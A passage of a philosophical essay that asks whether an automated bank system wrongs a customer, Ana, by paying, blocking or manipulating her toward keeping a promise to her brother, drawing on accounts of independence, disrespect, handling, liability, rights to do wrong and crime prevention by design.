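In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) uses the case against Mill's harm principle, which says that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Most liberals would want the law to forbid the nap, yet it harms nobody. Ripstein therefore proposes replacing Mill's principle with a "sovereignty principle". The name comes from Mill, who wrote a few sentences after stating the harm principle that "the individual is sovereign" over his own body and mind.

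One reply is that the nap only looks harmless. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, points out that even a careful intruder creates a small risk, which is hard to justify when the possible harm is great and there is little reason to run it. Edwards adds that if the law allowed harmless trespass, some intruders would run into owners they had thought were on holiday. People would spend more on locks, and those who couldn't afford them would feel less at ease in their own homes. Perhaps we are thinking of these dangers when we condemn the man in the bed.

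However, Edwards uses these points to show that a believer in the harm principle can support a law against trespass, and he accepts that the napper wrongs the owner. The risks don't explain that wrong very well. A plumber you have invited in is more likely to damage your house than the napper is, yet he doesn't wrong you by coming. Whether the visit is worth the risk doesn't explain the difference either. Even if the napper is exhausted, and the sleep does him far more good than the tiny risk does you harm, he should have asked.

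Another reply is that you would not want a stranger in your bed, so he frustrates one of your preferences even if you never find out. But people have strong preferences about many things that are none of their business. *Bosonic Ka-Ching Theory* (2015), a blog post, discusses a Mrs Grundy who might well prefer a kick in the shins to a neighbour who owns pornography. If frustrating her preferences were enough to wrong her, the neighbour would wrong her more than the kicker does. The post suggests that the law ignores her distress partly because distress is easy to conjure up, though probably not only for that reason. It also describes a camera hidden in a stranger's bedroom so well that nobody will ever find it, which seems a more legitimate concern for the law although it causes no distress. The obvious difference is that the bedroom belongs to the person being filmed, while the pornography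 doesn't belong to Mrs Grundy.

### From beds to decisions

The nap example supports the first premise, but it involves the use of a bed rather than a decision. In a closer case, a poll worker fills in your ballot exactly as you were about to. She hasn't touched your body or taken anything you own, and your candidate gets the same vote. Most people would say she has wronged you, because the vote was yours to cast.

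There are limits to what this shows. Suppose Ana's uncle hears about the promise and gives her brother the same sum while she is still deciding. Her decision now matters much less, and she may be sorry to have missed the chance to help. But the uncle spent his own money, and it is hard to see what duty to her he has breached. People have a claim to decide what happens to their own property, or what others do in their name, but not a claim that other people keep those decisions important. If the system had paid Ana's brother from the bank's profits, she would have had little to complain about.

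Why should these decisions be Ana's, if she might make them badly? According to Ripstein, what other people may do with your body and property depends only on your say-so. In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, Gardner agrees that your say-so settles what others must do even when you are being foolish. His example is a young person who wants a giant squid tattooed across their whole face. But he thinks this authority still needs a justification. Joseph Raz had argued that authorities are normally legitimate because they help people do what they already have reason to do. Gardner suggests that private property as a whole might pass a similar test. Owners waste things and are sometimes cruel with them, but there may be less waste and cruelty than under any other arrangement. If there isn't, Gardner says, it is time to try another.

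On that justification, the second premise depends partly on the facts. If machines handled everyone's property much more wisely than the owners did, Ana's claim to decide would be weaker. But Gardner also says that it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than to act wisely. A deontologist who thinks Ana's complaint would hold even if a machine decided more wisely than she does has to say that this is true of her decision.

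Richard Arneson doubts that anyone has shown that interfering with a person for their own good can wrong them without harming them. He thinks Joel Feinberg assembled the best available arguments against hard paternalism, which means overriding people's voluntary choices for their own good. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* concludes that these arguments all fail, and that their failure settles the matter about as firmly as argument ever settles anything in moral philosophy.

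Those who accept the argument still have to explain why taking a decision out of someone's hands breaches a duty to them. The three main answers are that it takes away the person's independence, that it disrespects their judgement, and that it treats them like an object instead of addressing them.

### Independence

Kant held that freedom is the only right people have simply because they are human. He defined it as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. *Force and Freedom* (Ripstein 2009) develops this idea into a theory of what people may do to one another.

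Other people's choices often affect us without wronging us. If someone buys the last quart of milk, you can't have milk in your coffee, but they haven't wronged you. A neighbour doesn't wrong you by taking down his own fence, even if that exposes your garden to the wind. Ripstein says such people only change the world in which you act. You can still decide what to do with whatever you have. A person wrongs you if they stop you from using your own powers, for example by handcuffing you, or if they use your powers for a purpose you haven't chosen. His example of the second wrong is a dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a campaigner against fluoride. Her teeth may be healthier, but she was entitled to decide what went on them.

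Ana's money is one of her means of pursuing her purposes, and in Pre-emption the system spends it on a purpose she hasn't yet adopted. It doesn't matter whether she would have adopted that purpose or whether it is good. The uncle, by contrast, is like the customer who buys the milk.

Wright (2022), in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"*, raises two objections. The first is that nobody can choose another person's ends. If a gunman orders you to dance, you dance to stay alive, which is your own end. Wright concludes that the gunman wrongs you by restricting your options, not by choosing for you. This is convincing about threats, but in Pre-emption the system pays without Ana doing or choosing anything. Wright also sets aside brainwashing, drugs and implants, which might damage a person's ability to choose at all, so the objection doesn't apply to Alteration.

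The other objection is more serious. The customer who takes the last of the milk does stop you from using your money to buy milk there, so he seems to interfere with your ability to pursue your ends. We think he is innocent because we assume you had no right to find milk on the shelf, but you might have that right if the shop were the only source of fresh food for miles. Wright argues that Ripstein therefore has to know what people are entitled to before he can say who has interfered with their freedom, even though freedom was supposed to explain those entitlements.

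The same circularity arises in Ana's case. The system interferes with her independence only if the money is still hers to control, and someone could say that half of it stopped being morally hers when she made the promise. The usual answer is that a promise to pay gives her brother a claim on Ana but doesn't make any of the money his. That seems right, but it relies on a view about promises and property that the idea of independence doesn't supply.

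Ripstein also doesn't think everyone who makes Ana pay would wrong her. He asks how an institution run by ordinary, fallible people could be entitled to demand what none of them could demand alone, and looks to Kant's account of public law for an answer. A court with proper authority might be entitled to order a payment that a bank has no right to make.

### Disrespect for judgement

Many people would put Ana's complaint differently and ask who the designers think they are. Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, from a 2000 article on contract law, captures this. People treat Ana paternalistically, on this definition, if they substitute their own judgement or action for hers, in a matter legitimately within her control, because they think theirs is better. They needn't be acting for Ana's good, so the definition can cover designers who pay her brother purely for his sake. Shiffrin thinks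 the attitude behind such behaviour is disrespectful.

*Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner 2024) sets out and criticises a related account by Jonathan Quong. In Quong's view, a paternalist makes a negative judgement about someone's reasoning, willpower or control of their emotions. Acting on that judgement treats an adult as unable to pursue their own good rationally, which denies or diminishes their moral status as a free and equal citizen. Quong is writing about people's judgement of their own good, whereas the designers in Ana's case doubt whether she will be fair to her brother. Most people would find that more insulting than doubts about whether they eat sensibly.

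The doubts may be correct, though, and Turner argues that it can't be wrong to hold a justified belief or to be moved by one. Everybody makes mistakes, so expecting someone to make one doesn't imply that they lack the ability to choose. Nor does equal moral status mean equal ability. A person who is bad at arithmetic has the same moral status as an accountant, and we don't have to pretend that she is good at it. If respecting people required us to pretend that they all choose equally well, Turner would rather give up that idea of respect.

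Turner does think that treating people as poor choosers can lower their *social* status, because others may come to think less of them. If Ana's neighbours learned that her bank keeps her promises for her, they might stop trusting her. But a loss of social status can't explain what is wrong with a payment that nobody ever hears about.

A better argument for the disrespect account is that judging better than someone doesn't entitle you to decide for them. Suppose a grandmaster watching a woman play chess in the park leans over and makes a brilliant move for her. He plays better than she does, and she would happily admit it. She is annoyed because he behaved as though playing better made it his game. Similarly, the designers can be right that their system judges better than Ana does and still be wrong to think that this entitles them to take over, and improving the system doesn't remove this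 disrespect.

But the grandmaster's move is insulting only because the game is the woman's, so the disrespect account can't establish that a decision was Ana's to make. It also doesn't cover some cases. Suppose the designers knew that Ana would decide to pay, admired her for it, and paid a week early to save her brother a bank charge. They didn't doubt her judgement or think theirs was better. She could still say that they should have asked her, and the independence account explains why.

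### Addressing people and handling them

The handling account comes from Jürgen Habermas, who was worried about parents choosing their children's genes. He contrasted such choices with what he called communicative action, in which people give each other reasons that either side can accept or dispute. Sparrow uses the contrast to explain why moral education is compatible with freedom but biomedical manipulation isn't.

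A teacher who tells a pupil that cheating is unfair must be able to defend that claim if the pupil asks why, and be open to the pupil having a better argument. In that sense they meet as equals. The requirement applies even to the parents of a baby who can't yet answer back. Someone who gives the pupil a drug to make him honest offers him nothing to accept or dispute, and the only question about the drug is whether it works. Sparrow holds that the difference remains even if the lesson and the drug have the same effect on the pupil's brain, because it lies in how one person has treated another.

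Douglas gives an example in which two methods produce the same bodily change. A lion is on the loose, and Ingrid wants Jarvis to have a surge of stress hormones so that he will be ready to run. She tells him about the lion, and his hormones surge. If she had instead released a gas that stimulated his adrenal glands, she would have trespassed on his body, but telling him the truth does not seem to be a trespass.

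One explanation is that Jarvis's reaction to the warning, unlike his reaction to the gas, is sensitive to reasons. If he had known that Ingrid was a prankster, or that the lion was a tame cub, he would probably have stayed calm, but the gas would have worked regardless. Douglas shows that this explanation has trouble with another case. On a date with Pim, Octavia wears a perfume that makes him more attracted to her, though it doesn't smell especially nice or tell him anything about her. His reaction isn't sensitive to reasons either, but it would be odd to accuse her of trespassing on his body. Douglas doesn't claim to have solved this problem. It also arises for the handling account, which has to explain why a hidden adjustment to Ana's moods is objectionable when perfume is not.

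Another problem is that much moral education isn't conversation. Parents praise, frown and send children to their rooms, and some of this is closer to training a dog than to arguing with an equal. Sparrow concedes in a note that Habermas may have exaggerated how much moral education happens through language. But he thinks Habermas was describing the basic logic of the two activities, not how effective they are or how easily people can resist them. The best version of this reply is that parents have to answer for what they did. A grown child can ask why her parents made her share her toys, and they owe her a reason she could accept.

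Telling Ana about the mood adjustment afterwards, and explaining why they had made it, would not excuse her designers. The explanation would come too late to give her a reason to change her mind, because the adjustment would have changed it whether or not the explanation was any good.

### The parity principle and pink prison cells

The neuroethicist Neil Levy denies that the method matters in itself. As Pugh describes it, Levy's parity principle is that we should judge an intervention in someone's brain by its costs and benefits, broadly construed, and not by what kind of intervention it is. On this view, a conversation and a mood adjustment are morally equivalent if they would have the same costs and benefits for Ana and everyone else.

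The principle gets its appeal from ordinary practices that change people without giving them reasons. In an earlier paper, Douglas imagined someone who wants to care more about global poverty and sets his television to flash disturbing pictures of it, too briefly for him to notice. This seems permissible, but Harris replied that the man had reasoned his way to the plan. Pugh points out that this is true only because the man chose the plan himself, and that his reasoning would not be involved if somebody else had set up the television.

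Pugh's own example is Baker-Miller pink, a colour that studies suggested reduces aggression. After those studies, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells pink and had fewer violent confrontations, although nobody had reasoned with the prisoners. If painting the cells was permissible, it is hard to see why a harmless drug with the same effect would not be.

Pugh reconstructs an account of relational freedom from the work of Sparrow and Hauskeller to see whether critics of moral enhancement have an answer. On this account, a desire is unfree if another person controlled how it was formed. A psychiatric disorder can give someone a desire that bypasses their reasoning, but it doesn't reduce their relational freedom because no one else is in control. Savulescu and Persson argue that women are by nature more altruistic than men and no less free. Someone who accepts the relational account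 can agree, and still say that a drug that made men equally altruistic would reduce their freedom, because another person would have imposed the change.

Hauskeller thinks relational freedom matters more than preventing harm. He argues that if third parties engineered our motives, we might stop seeing each other as free and equal, as morality requires. Pugh, who doesn't defend the account, replies with a dilemma. If relational freedom has only modest value, preventing serious harm will outweigh it. If it is the foundation of morality, anyone who paints a prison cell pink to calm inmates undermines that foundation, which is absurd.

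This is a strong objection to Hauskeller, but a deontologist can reply that breaches of the same duty can be large or small. Treading on someone's toe and breaking their leg both interfere with their body. Painting a cell pink may be a very slight case of handling people, or not a case at all, since the prisoners can see the walls and ask about them. Pugh mentions a similar proposal by Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who think that people have most control over influences they can perceive. Visibility is only a partial answer, because a prisoner can see that the wall is pink without knowing what the colour is for. A deontologist who appeals to the size of a breach must also accept that small breaches are easy to justify, so a slight and temporary change to Ana's mood might be justified if her brother were about to lose his home.

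Levy's principle is also a weaker objection to the handling account than it first appears. Costs "broadly construed" might include the fact that someone has handled Ana like an object. If they do, the principle allows conversation and manipulation to differ morally even when everything else is equal. To use it against Sparrow, a critic has to show that being handled is not a cost in itself, which is the point in dispute.

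### What the three accounts imply for Ana

The accounts agree about the easy cases and divide over the others.

| Variant | Independence | Disrespect | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No complaint. She spends her own money on a purpose she has adopted. | No complaint. The decision stays with her. | No complaint, if the system would have listened to her reply. |
| Pre-emption | Clear complaint. The system spends her money without her. | Depends on whether the designers thought they could judge better than she could. | Doubtful. Nobody consults her, but nobody tampers with her either. |
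| Blocking | Complaint, unless her promise or some public authority entitles others to stop her. | Complaint, if the designers assume that being right entitles them to overrule her. | Weak complaint. The system acts on her money and leaves her mind alone. |
| Alteration | Complaint. Somebody uses her power of choice for their own purpose. | Complaint. Somebody puts their judgement in place of hers. | Clearest complaint of all. |
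| Standby | Possible complaint. She could not have moved the money, though she never tried. | Depends on why the designers thought she needed a safeguard. | No complaint. Her own reasoning settles the matter. |

The independence and handling accounts differ most over Pre-emption. On the independence account, the wrong is using what belongs to Ana without involving her, so Pre-emption is as clear an example as the dentist and the fluoride. On the handling account, the wrong is working on a person as though she were a mechanism, which the system hasn't done because it ignored Ana altogether. Sparrow might say that ignoring someone is another way of failing to address her. But we ignore most people most of the time, and this is wrong only when we owe them a hearing. To explain why the system owed Ana one, the handling account would have to borrow the idea that the money was hers.

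The handling account explains better than the independence account why Alteration seems worse than Blocking. The independence account can say that Ana's mind is more intimately hers than her bank account is, but it treats both as things that other people must not use without her consent. According to the handling account, Blocking leaves Ana able to object, complain to the bank or be persuaded, whereas Alteration acts on the abilities she would need to do these things.

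The accounts also differ over Standby. An independence theorist can say that the system restricts Ana, just as handcuffs restrict a woman who happens to be sitting still. A believer in non-domination would say much the same. On the handling account, Ana thought about her promise and acted on her conclusion, and nobody interfered with her thinking or her action.

Even Persuasion is less innocent than it looks. Suppose the system gave Ana reasons only because it predicted that they would work, and would otherwise have adjusted her moods. Everything it told her was true, and she judged it for herself. But if she had replied that her brother had released her from the promise, the system would have treated this as an obstacle, because it was only trying to get the money paid. It would have been choosing its words only for their effect on her. On the independence account, nothing is wrong here,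 since Ana made up her own mind. A follower of Habermas would ask whether her reasons could also have changed the system's mind.

### Whether a machine can disrespect anyone

A falling branch can break your window without trespassing. Douglas likewise holds that only a moral agent, meaning one with all the capacities needed to bear moral duties, can trespass on someone's body. Relational freedom has a similar limit, because it concerns control by other agents. If Ana's system lacks those capacities, she has no complaint against the system itself, just as she would have none against the branch. A machine that had them could wrong her in its own right.

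The people who build and run the system do have duties to Ana. On the independence account, they can breach those duties through a machine, as a burglar can with a crowbar, because they are still the ones who used her money. The same is true of handling, since the designers wrote a program that adjusted her moods when they could have written one that talked to her.

Disrespect is harder to attribute to the designers, because it depends on what somebody thought of Ana, and they may never have heard of her. Turner discusses a similar problem about the state. When a law makes everyone wear a seat belt, no official has formed a view about your driving. Turner thinks this distance is an advantage, since general rules are less likely to stigmatise people and don't create an awkward personal relationship between whoever interferes and the person affected. Whether there is disrespect depends on the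 attitude of those who make and carry out the policy. They may believe they can get better results for people than those people would get for themselves, without feeling superior to them.

By this standard, a system that pays every promised share for every customer implies little about Ana's character. A system that predicted from her messages that she would cheat her brother would be more like a suspicious friend, except that perhaps nobody would ever read the prediction. Even if nobody did, the designers decided that such a prediction was reason enough to act without asking the customer. That decision reflects an attitude towards all their customers, and Ana can resent it on her own behalf.

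In some cases, nobody may have had any such attitude. Suppose the bank built the system to pay household bills, and the system learned to pay moral debts in a way that no one intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Like a careful owner whose dog has got into the neighbour's garden, the bank would have to put things right, but it would not have shown Ana any disrespect. If the engineers found out and left the system running because the results were good, they would themselves have decided to bypass her.

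## Whether someone about to do wrong can complain of being stopped

If a man is about to stab someone and a passer-by grabs his arm, nobody thinks she owes him an apology. Yet the deontological accounts of what is wrong with bypassing Ana seem to apply to the man too. The passer-by interferes with his body, substitutes her judgement for his and gives him no reasons. Deontologists need to explain why he has no complaint, and whether that explanation also covers Ana when she decides to keep the money she promised her brother.

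### Force that protects freedom

Kant's explanation is that force is consistent with freedom when it stops someone from taking freedom away. Say a kidnapper locks a woman in his cellar and the police break down the door. They use force against him, but only to undo the force he is using against her. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant calls this hindering a hindrance to freedom. His argument runs roughly as follows:

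1. An act is wrong, in the sense that concerns the law, if it hinders a freedom that everyone can have equally.
2. Whatever counteracts a hindrance to freedom supports that freedom.
3. So force that counteracts such an act is consistent with equal freedom for everyone.

The kidnapper's freedom never included control over the woman, so this argument doesn't depend on weighing his freedom against hers. It would hold even if he wanted to keep her more than she wanted to leave.

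It also covers fewer wrongs than it may seem to. Ingratitude and meanness are wrong, but they don't hinder anyone's freedom in Kant's sense, so nobody may force people to be grateful or generous. Ana's case is harder to place because she promised a gift. Kant thought that someone who accepts a promise acquires a right to have it kept, but he hesitated over promises of gifts. He says we shouldn't presume that people who promise a gift have agreed to let others force them to hand it over. He still thought a court would have to enforce the promise unless the giver had expressly kept the freedom to change her mind, since a court can rely only on what is certain.

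Courts would take the other view in Ana's case, because English law generally doesn't make people keep a promise to give a gift unless the promise is in a deed. So a bank that pays Ana's brother is enforcing a promise that the courts would not enforce.

### How an attacker loses his complaint

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher best known for his work on the ethics of war, holds that someone who is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm becomes *liable* to defensive force. The attacker loses his right against that force, so a person who uses it doesn't wrong him.

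Being liable is different from deserving to suffer. A murderer may deserve punishment long after the danger has passed, but an attacker is liable only to force that helps protect his victim. If the passer-by could stop the man by shouting, McMahan would say she wrongs him by breaking his arm.

McMahan thinks a person can be liable to defensive force without being guilty. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the driver is liable because she chose to do something that carries a small risk of killing people and the pedestrian did not. Many philosophers find this harsh, but it is much easier to accept the same conclusion about someone who intends to kill.

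McMahan's account supplies the separate argument that Persson and Savulescu need for their claim that a right to autonomy doesn't include a right to commit atrocities. If McMahan is correct, the attacker can't appeal to such a right, because the attacker has lost his protection against whatever is necessary to save his victim.

But a person becomes liable to be stopped only once he poses a threat. Persson and Savulescu remark that people approve of anticipating terrorist attacks and stopping them early. A man who has built a bomb already threatens somebody, but one who will probably decide to build a bomb next month doesn't yet, so a machine that changes his mind today acts before he is liable to anything. How the bomber is stopped matters too. If the police can safely arrest him, protecting his victims doesn't require anyone to alter his intentions. If the only alternative is to shoot him,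 he could hardly complain that they changed his mind instead.

### A right to do wrong

Some wrongdoers still seem to be protected from being stopped. In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), Jeremy Waldron argues that people can have a moral right to do what is morally wrong. His examples include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, someone who works for an organisation with racist leanings, and a man who is rude to the other people in his railway carriage.

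A right to do wrong would be a contradiction if having a right to do something meant that it was permissible. But Waldron uses "right" to mean that other people have a duty not to interfere. *A Legal Right to Do Legal Wrong* (Herstein 2015) describes the legal version as a right that shields someone from enforcement of a duty they still have. Diplomatic immunity looks like an example. A diplomat who parks on a pedestrian crossing breaks a law that applies to her, but the host country can't prosecute her for it.

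Thomas Wright's *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (2009) reconstructs Waldron's argument for a right to do wrong. Rights protect ranges of choice. We decide that choosing one's associates matters to a person's integrity and to defining who they are, and the right to join the chess club, the Labour Party or a racist organisation follows from that, without our having to assess each choice separately. If we took out every option that was morally wrong or morally required, only morally neutral ones would remain, and Waldron observes that these are the choices for which people are least likely to need rights.

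The right to do wrong has to be limited to certain areas of life. As Thomas Wright points out, violating a right is itself wrong, so a general right to do wrong would also protect the people who violated it.

Critics, beginning with William Galston in 1983, have argued that people would still have important choices to make without a right to do wrong. Whether to become a nurse or a musician, or which of two people to marry, can shape a whole life without either option being wrong. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, adds that permissible acts can also differ morally. One person does only what duty requires and another does far more, so people can develop their characters without any protected wrongdoing. Bolinger thinks we believe in a right to do wrong out of caution, because interfering wrongly is riskier than holding back wrongly.

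Herstein answered earlier critics in a 2012 article, arguing that an autonomous life includes deciding what sort of moral person to be, which requires some protected room to decide badly. He accepted that some objections weaken the case for a right to do wrong, or show that it applies less often, but he denied that any make the idea incoherent. This seems fair, because a woman who may choose only among decent ways of treating her estranged father still has a choice, but she hasn't decided whether to treat him decently.

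Thomas Wright asks why, if rights exist to serve autonomy, we shouldn't check whether a particular choice serves it. Joining a racist organisation, for example, probably doesn't. He answers that the people checking would be fallible and biased, so it is better to leave whole areas of choice alone. Like other arguments for rules, this one is weaker against a system that seldom makes mistakes.

Wright also offers a defence that doesn't depend on the interferer's mistakes. We must be able to justify a restriction to the person we restrict, and if our reason is that her act is wrong, she has to know that it is. Wright applies this to harmless wrongs, and it protects people only as long as they don't realise they are doing wrong. Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, uses a test that doesn't depend on what the person knows. On this view, rights protect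 acts whose morality people can reasonably disagree about, and nobody has a right against interference with an act that is unquestionably wrong.

A right to do wrong protects people from only some kinds of response. Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of notes for a philosophy course, records a student's objection that Waldron has shown only that wrongdoers are protected against some kinds of interference. Waldron could agree. The other passengers may glare at the rude man but may not throw him off the train. Osiel (2019), in *The Right to Do Wrong*, argues that societies rely on such disapproval. The law lets people declare bankruptcy and say offensive things, but stigma and outrage discourage them from doing so whenever it suits them.

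### Ana and the assailant

Unlike the lottery winner, who owes nothing to any particular charity, Ana owes her brother half the estate, so she can't say that keeping his share concerns only her. If breaching a duty to someone were enough to make a person liable to force, she would be in the same position as the man with the knife, only with less at stake.

But someone can have a claim without being entitled to enforce it. If a friend promises to lend you his car and then changes his mind, he wrongs you, but you may not take the keys from his pocket. If he is about to drive at you, however, you may knock the keys out of his hand. An assailant attacks something his victim already has, her life or her body, and she can defend it by keeping him away. A friend who breaks his promise has only failed to give you something that is still his, and you would have to take it from him to enforce your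 claim.

Ana is more like the friend. Her brother has a claim to be given the money, but it is still hers. The distinction isn't absolute, since courts take money from people who don't repay loans. But a lender has parted with something, and a court hears the borrower before it decides. If Ana's brother had given up his flat in reliance on her promise, he would be closer to the lender, and she would have a weaker case for being left alone.

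McMahan's account also treats two of the variants differently. In Pre-emption, Ana hasn't decided anything, so she poses no threat to her brother and can't have lost any protection by posing one. In Blocking, she tries to move the money out of reach. McMahan developed his account for violent attacks, but someone could extend it and say that she is now responsible for a threatened injustice and can't complain about a proportionate response. But liability extends only to what is necessary. If the bank could protect her brother by freezing the money until somebody had heard her side, it would not be justified in paying him straight away.

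Ana's side might be worth hearing if, say, she believes the promise lapsed when her brother stopped visiting their dying mother. If Wright's defence extended to wrongs that affect other people, her sincere belief would protect her. Callaghan would ask whether a reasonable person could share it. If she has talked herself into an absurd belief, she would pass Wright's test but fail Callaghan's. Callaghan's test seems better here, since her brother shouldn't lose his protection just because she has deceived herself.

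If she knows that she is cheating her brother, both tests go against her. She can still say that a bank has no business enforcing a promise the law leaves to her conscience, but that complaint is rather weak while she is wronging him. She has a much stronger complaint in Pre-emption, where she had done nothing to lose her protection.

### Rules people can break and designs they can't

A red-light camera photographs drivers who run a red light so that the police can fine them, while a car that brakes automatically at red lights makes the offence impossible. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, calls measures of the second kind "impossibility structures" when a government imposes them. Ordinary law enforcement forbids an act but leaves people able to do it. Rosenthal (2011), in *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)*, discusses digital devices that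 prevent their owners from breaking the law. According to Rich, Rosenthal sees such devices as a more effective version of familiar controls, like locks that make cars harder to steal. Rich thinks this view misses a change in how the state treats people, because deterrence addresses a person's decision, while an impossibility structure only stops them from carrying it out.

Liability can't justify these measures, since most of the people they restrict threaten nobody. When a court orders a convicted drunk driver to fit a lock that tests his breath before the car will start, it bases the order on what he did. Rich notes that a government that requires a lock in every car needs another justification. It could say that it takes away nothing anyone is entitled to, because there is no legal right to commit crimes.

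Roger Brownsword has reservations about preventing crime by design, which he calls "technological management". In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* (Beyleveld and Brownsword, 2019), he and Deryck Beyleveld point out that a rule gives people moral or practical reasons to comply, but a design only removes the option of not complying. People who would have complied because it was right can no longer show it, and in time they may forget that there was a moral reason. People who would have broken the rule never have to answer for it, so nobody finds out that they needed persuading.

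*Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (Kerr 2010) is about the technology that controls what people can do with films, music and software. Kerr emphasises that locks matter for what they permit as well as what they prevent, since whoever holds the key sets the terms on which everybody else may act. Rosenthal's abstract mentions that in early 2010 Apple used its power to remove apps from people's devices to get rid of sexually suggestive ones. Users who thought the apps were harmless could not break a rule and then argue their case at a trial. Kerr also fears that if such locks were everywhere, people would get too little practice in moral judgement, which is chiefly a concern about character.

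Victims have a powerful reply to these arguments. Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss the 2017 attacks in which men drove vehicles into pedestrians on two London bridges. A trial can hold an attacker to account and perhaps teach him something, but it comes too late for the people he has killed. Beyleveld and Brownsword also cite a report that automatic brakes reduced the damage when an attacker drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016. Rich reports that accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. Preventing drunk driving would also keep many drivers out of prison and spare sober drivers the checkpoints where police stop everyone to catch a few.

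This reply rests on the pedestrians' rights as well as on good consequences. Pedestrians have a right not to be run over, and punishing the driver doesn't restore what that right protects. A concrete barrier along the pavement wrongs no driver, including one who came to the bridge to kill people.

So making a wrong impossible doesn't always give the would-be wrongdoer a complaint. How the design works matters more. In a newspaper article quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich argues that perfect prevention can be acceptable for strict-liability crimes, where guilt doesn't depend on what the offender was thinking. For most other crimes, he thinks, it would threaten people's freedom of thought, "even when those thoughts turn to crime". A barrier can stop a car on the pavement whatever the driver's reason for being there, and an alcohol sensor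 can work whatever somebody's reason for drinking. But a device that prevented theft would have to use what people were thinking to distinguish a thief from a man who picks up the wrong coat by mistake.

Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that there is no general reason to treat technological management as a last resort. They make an exception for cases where people can reasonably doubt that the measure protects anything essential.

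### Speed assistance in European cars

A 2019 European Union regulation has required intelligent speed assistance, a system that falls between a rule and a barrier, in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, from digital maps, or from both, and responds when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can use a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a function that gently slows the car.

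The driver can override the system by ignoring its warnings or, if the pedal resists or the car slows down, by pressing harder on the accelerator. She can also switch it off, though it comes back on the next time she starts the car. The regulation expressly requires that drivers remain able to go faster than the system suggests.

The system reminds the driver of the limit, makes it a little less comfortable to ignore, and leaves the decision to her, so it doesn't bypass her. A strict limiter would presumably prevent more speeding, and a driver who only wanted to get home sooner could hardly claim a right to endanger pedestrians. But people would probably resist it. Rich reports that when the United States briefly required new cars in the 1970s not to start until the driver had fastened the seat belt, the public outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement. That measure mainly protected drivers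 from themselves, whereas speed limits also protect other people, so the objection to a limiter should be weaker.

The better argument for the override is that some drivers who exceed the limit aren't doing wrong. The system may have misread a sign, or the driver may have a good reason to hurry.

### People who weren't about to do wrong

Rich gives the examples of someone who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters a forbidden port in a storm. A prosecutor will probably drop such a case, or a court will accept a defence of necessity, but a limiter without an override would hold the car back. Rich suggests building in exceptions for emergencies, and admits that people will abuse them. The European system lets any driver override it, so drivers who are only impatient can speed too.

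The arguments for stopping an assailant don't apply to the driver on the way to hospital if the road is clear and she drives carefully. She hinders nobody's freedom and threatens no unjust harm. If a machine makes her arrive too late, her passenger has a complaint as well.

Civil disobedience raises a different problem, because breaking the law can be part of the protest. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama. Beyleveld and Brownsword quote Evgeny Morozov's argument that this was possible only because the bus was inefficient. The driver couldn't predict how many white passengers would board, so he had to keep changing the seating. A system with sensors and facial recognition would have assigned the seats in advance, so Parks would never have been sitting where she could refuse to move.

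Parks was doing nothing wrong, so enforcing the rule wronged her whether a policeman or a machine did it. But an efficient machine would also have taken away her chance to refuse in public. Rich adds that Americans have often had to break a law before a court would strike it down. The Supreme Court ended Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after Richard and Mildred Loving challenged their convictions for breaking it, and it struck down Texas's bans on flag burning and gay sex in the same way. A promise to use impossibility structures only for just laws would be hard to keep, because people often discover that a law is unjust when somebody breaks it and others have to decide whether to punish that person.

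Finally, a system may stop people by mistake. Even a very accurate one can do this often if the wrong it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are about to commit a serious crime. A system identifies 99 of them and wrongly picks out one in a thousand of everybody else, or about 1,000 innocent people. Only 9 per cent of the people it stops were then going to commit the crime. To raise that to 95 per cent, the system could wrongly pick out no more than about five people, or one in 200,000.

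Beyleveld and Brownsword think that anyone who takes preventive measures against a person should have to show beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, that the person would otherwise have committed the crime. One objection is that stopping an innocent man harms him less than convicting him, especially if nobody hears about it. They reply that public shame is a lesser injustice than the state's decision, based on his profile and not on anything he has done, to stop presuming that he will respect other people's rights. McMahan's account similarly implies that a man who only appears to be an attacker hasn't made himself liable to force, so stopping him by force wrongs him, even if the person who did it made a reasonable mistake and deserves no blame.

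Such mistakes are also hard to correct. Suppose Ana moves the money to an account that pays better interest, meaning to pay her brother on Friday. The system classifies this as an attempt to cheat him and pays him on Thursday. Ana can't produce the payment she would have made, whereas a man wrongly convicted of burglary can hope someone will find the real burglar. Beyleveld and Brownsword point out that courts, too, have only evidence of what happened, so it still makes sense to say that the system was wrong about her. They would give her the right to demand an explanation and challenge the restriction, but she can't use that right if the bank never tells her what it did.

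## Virtue ethics and good results the agent did not choose

When the system pays Ana's brother a day before she meant to, he gets his money, but she doesn't get to act on her good intention. Virtue ethicists would say she has lost something, whether or not the bank had a right to step in, because living well includes doing good things oneself.

### Aristotle's three conditions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle points out that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck, or because another person told them what to say. We credit them with knowing grammar only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge. He thinks virtue is more demanding still. To act justly, and not merely do what a just person would do, someone must meet three conditions:

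1. They know what they are doing.
2. They choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
3. They act from a firm and settled character.

In Pre-emption, Ana meets none of them. She doesn't know about the payment, so she can't have chosen it, and it doesn't come from her character. Strictly speaking, she hasn't acted. In Blocking she has acted, but she chose to keep the money.

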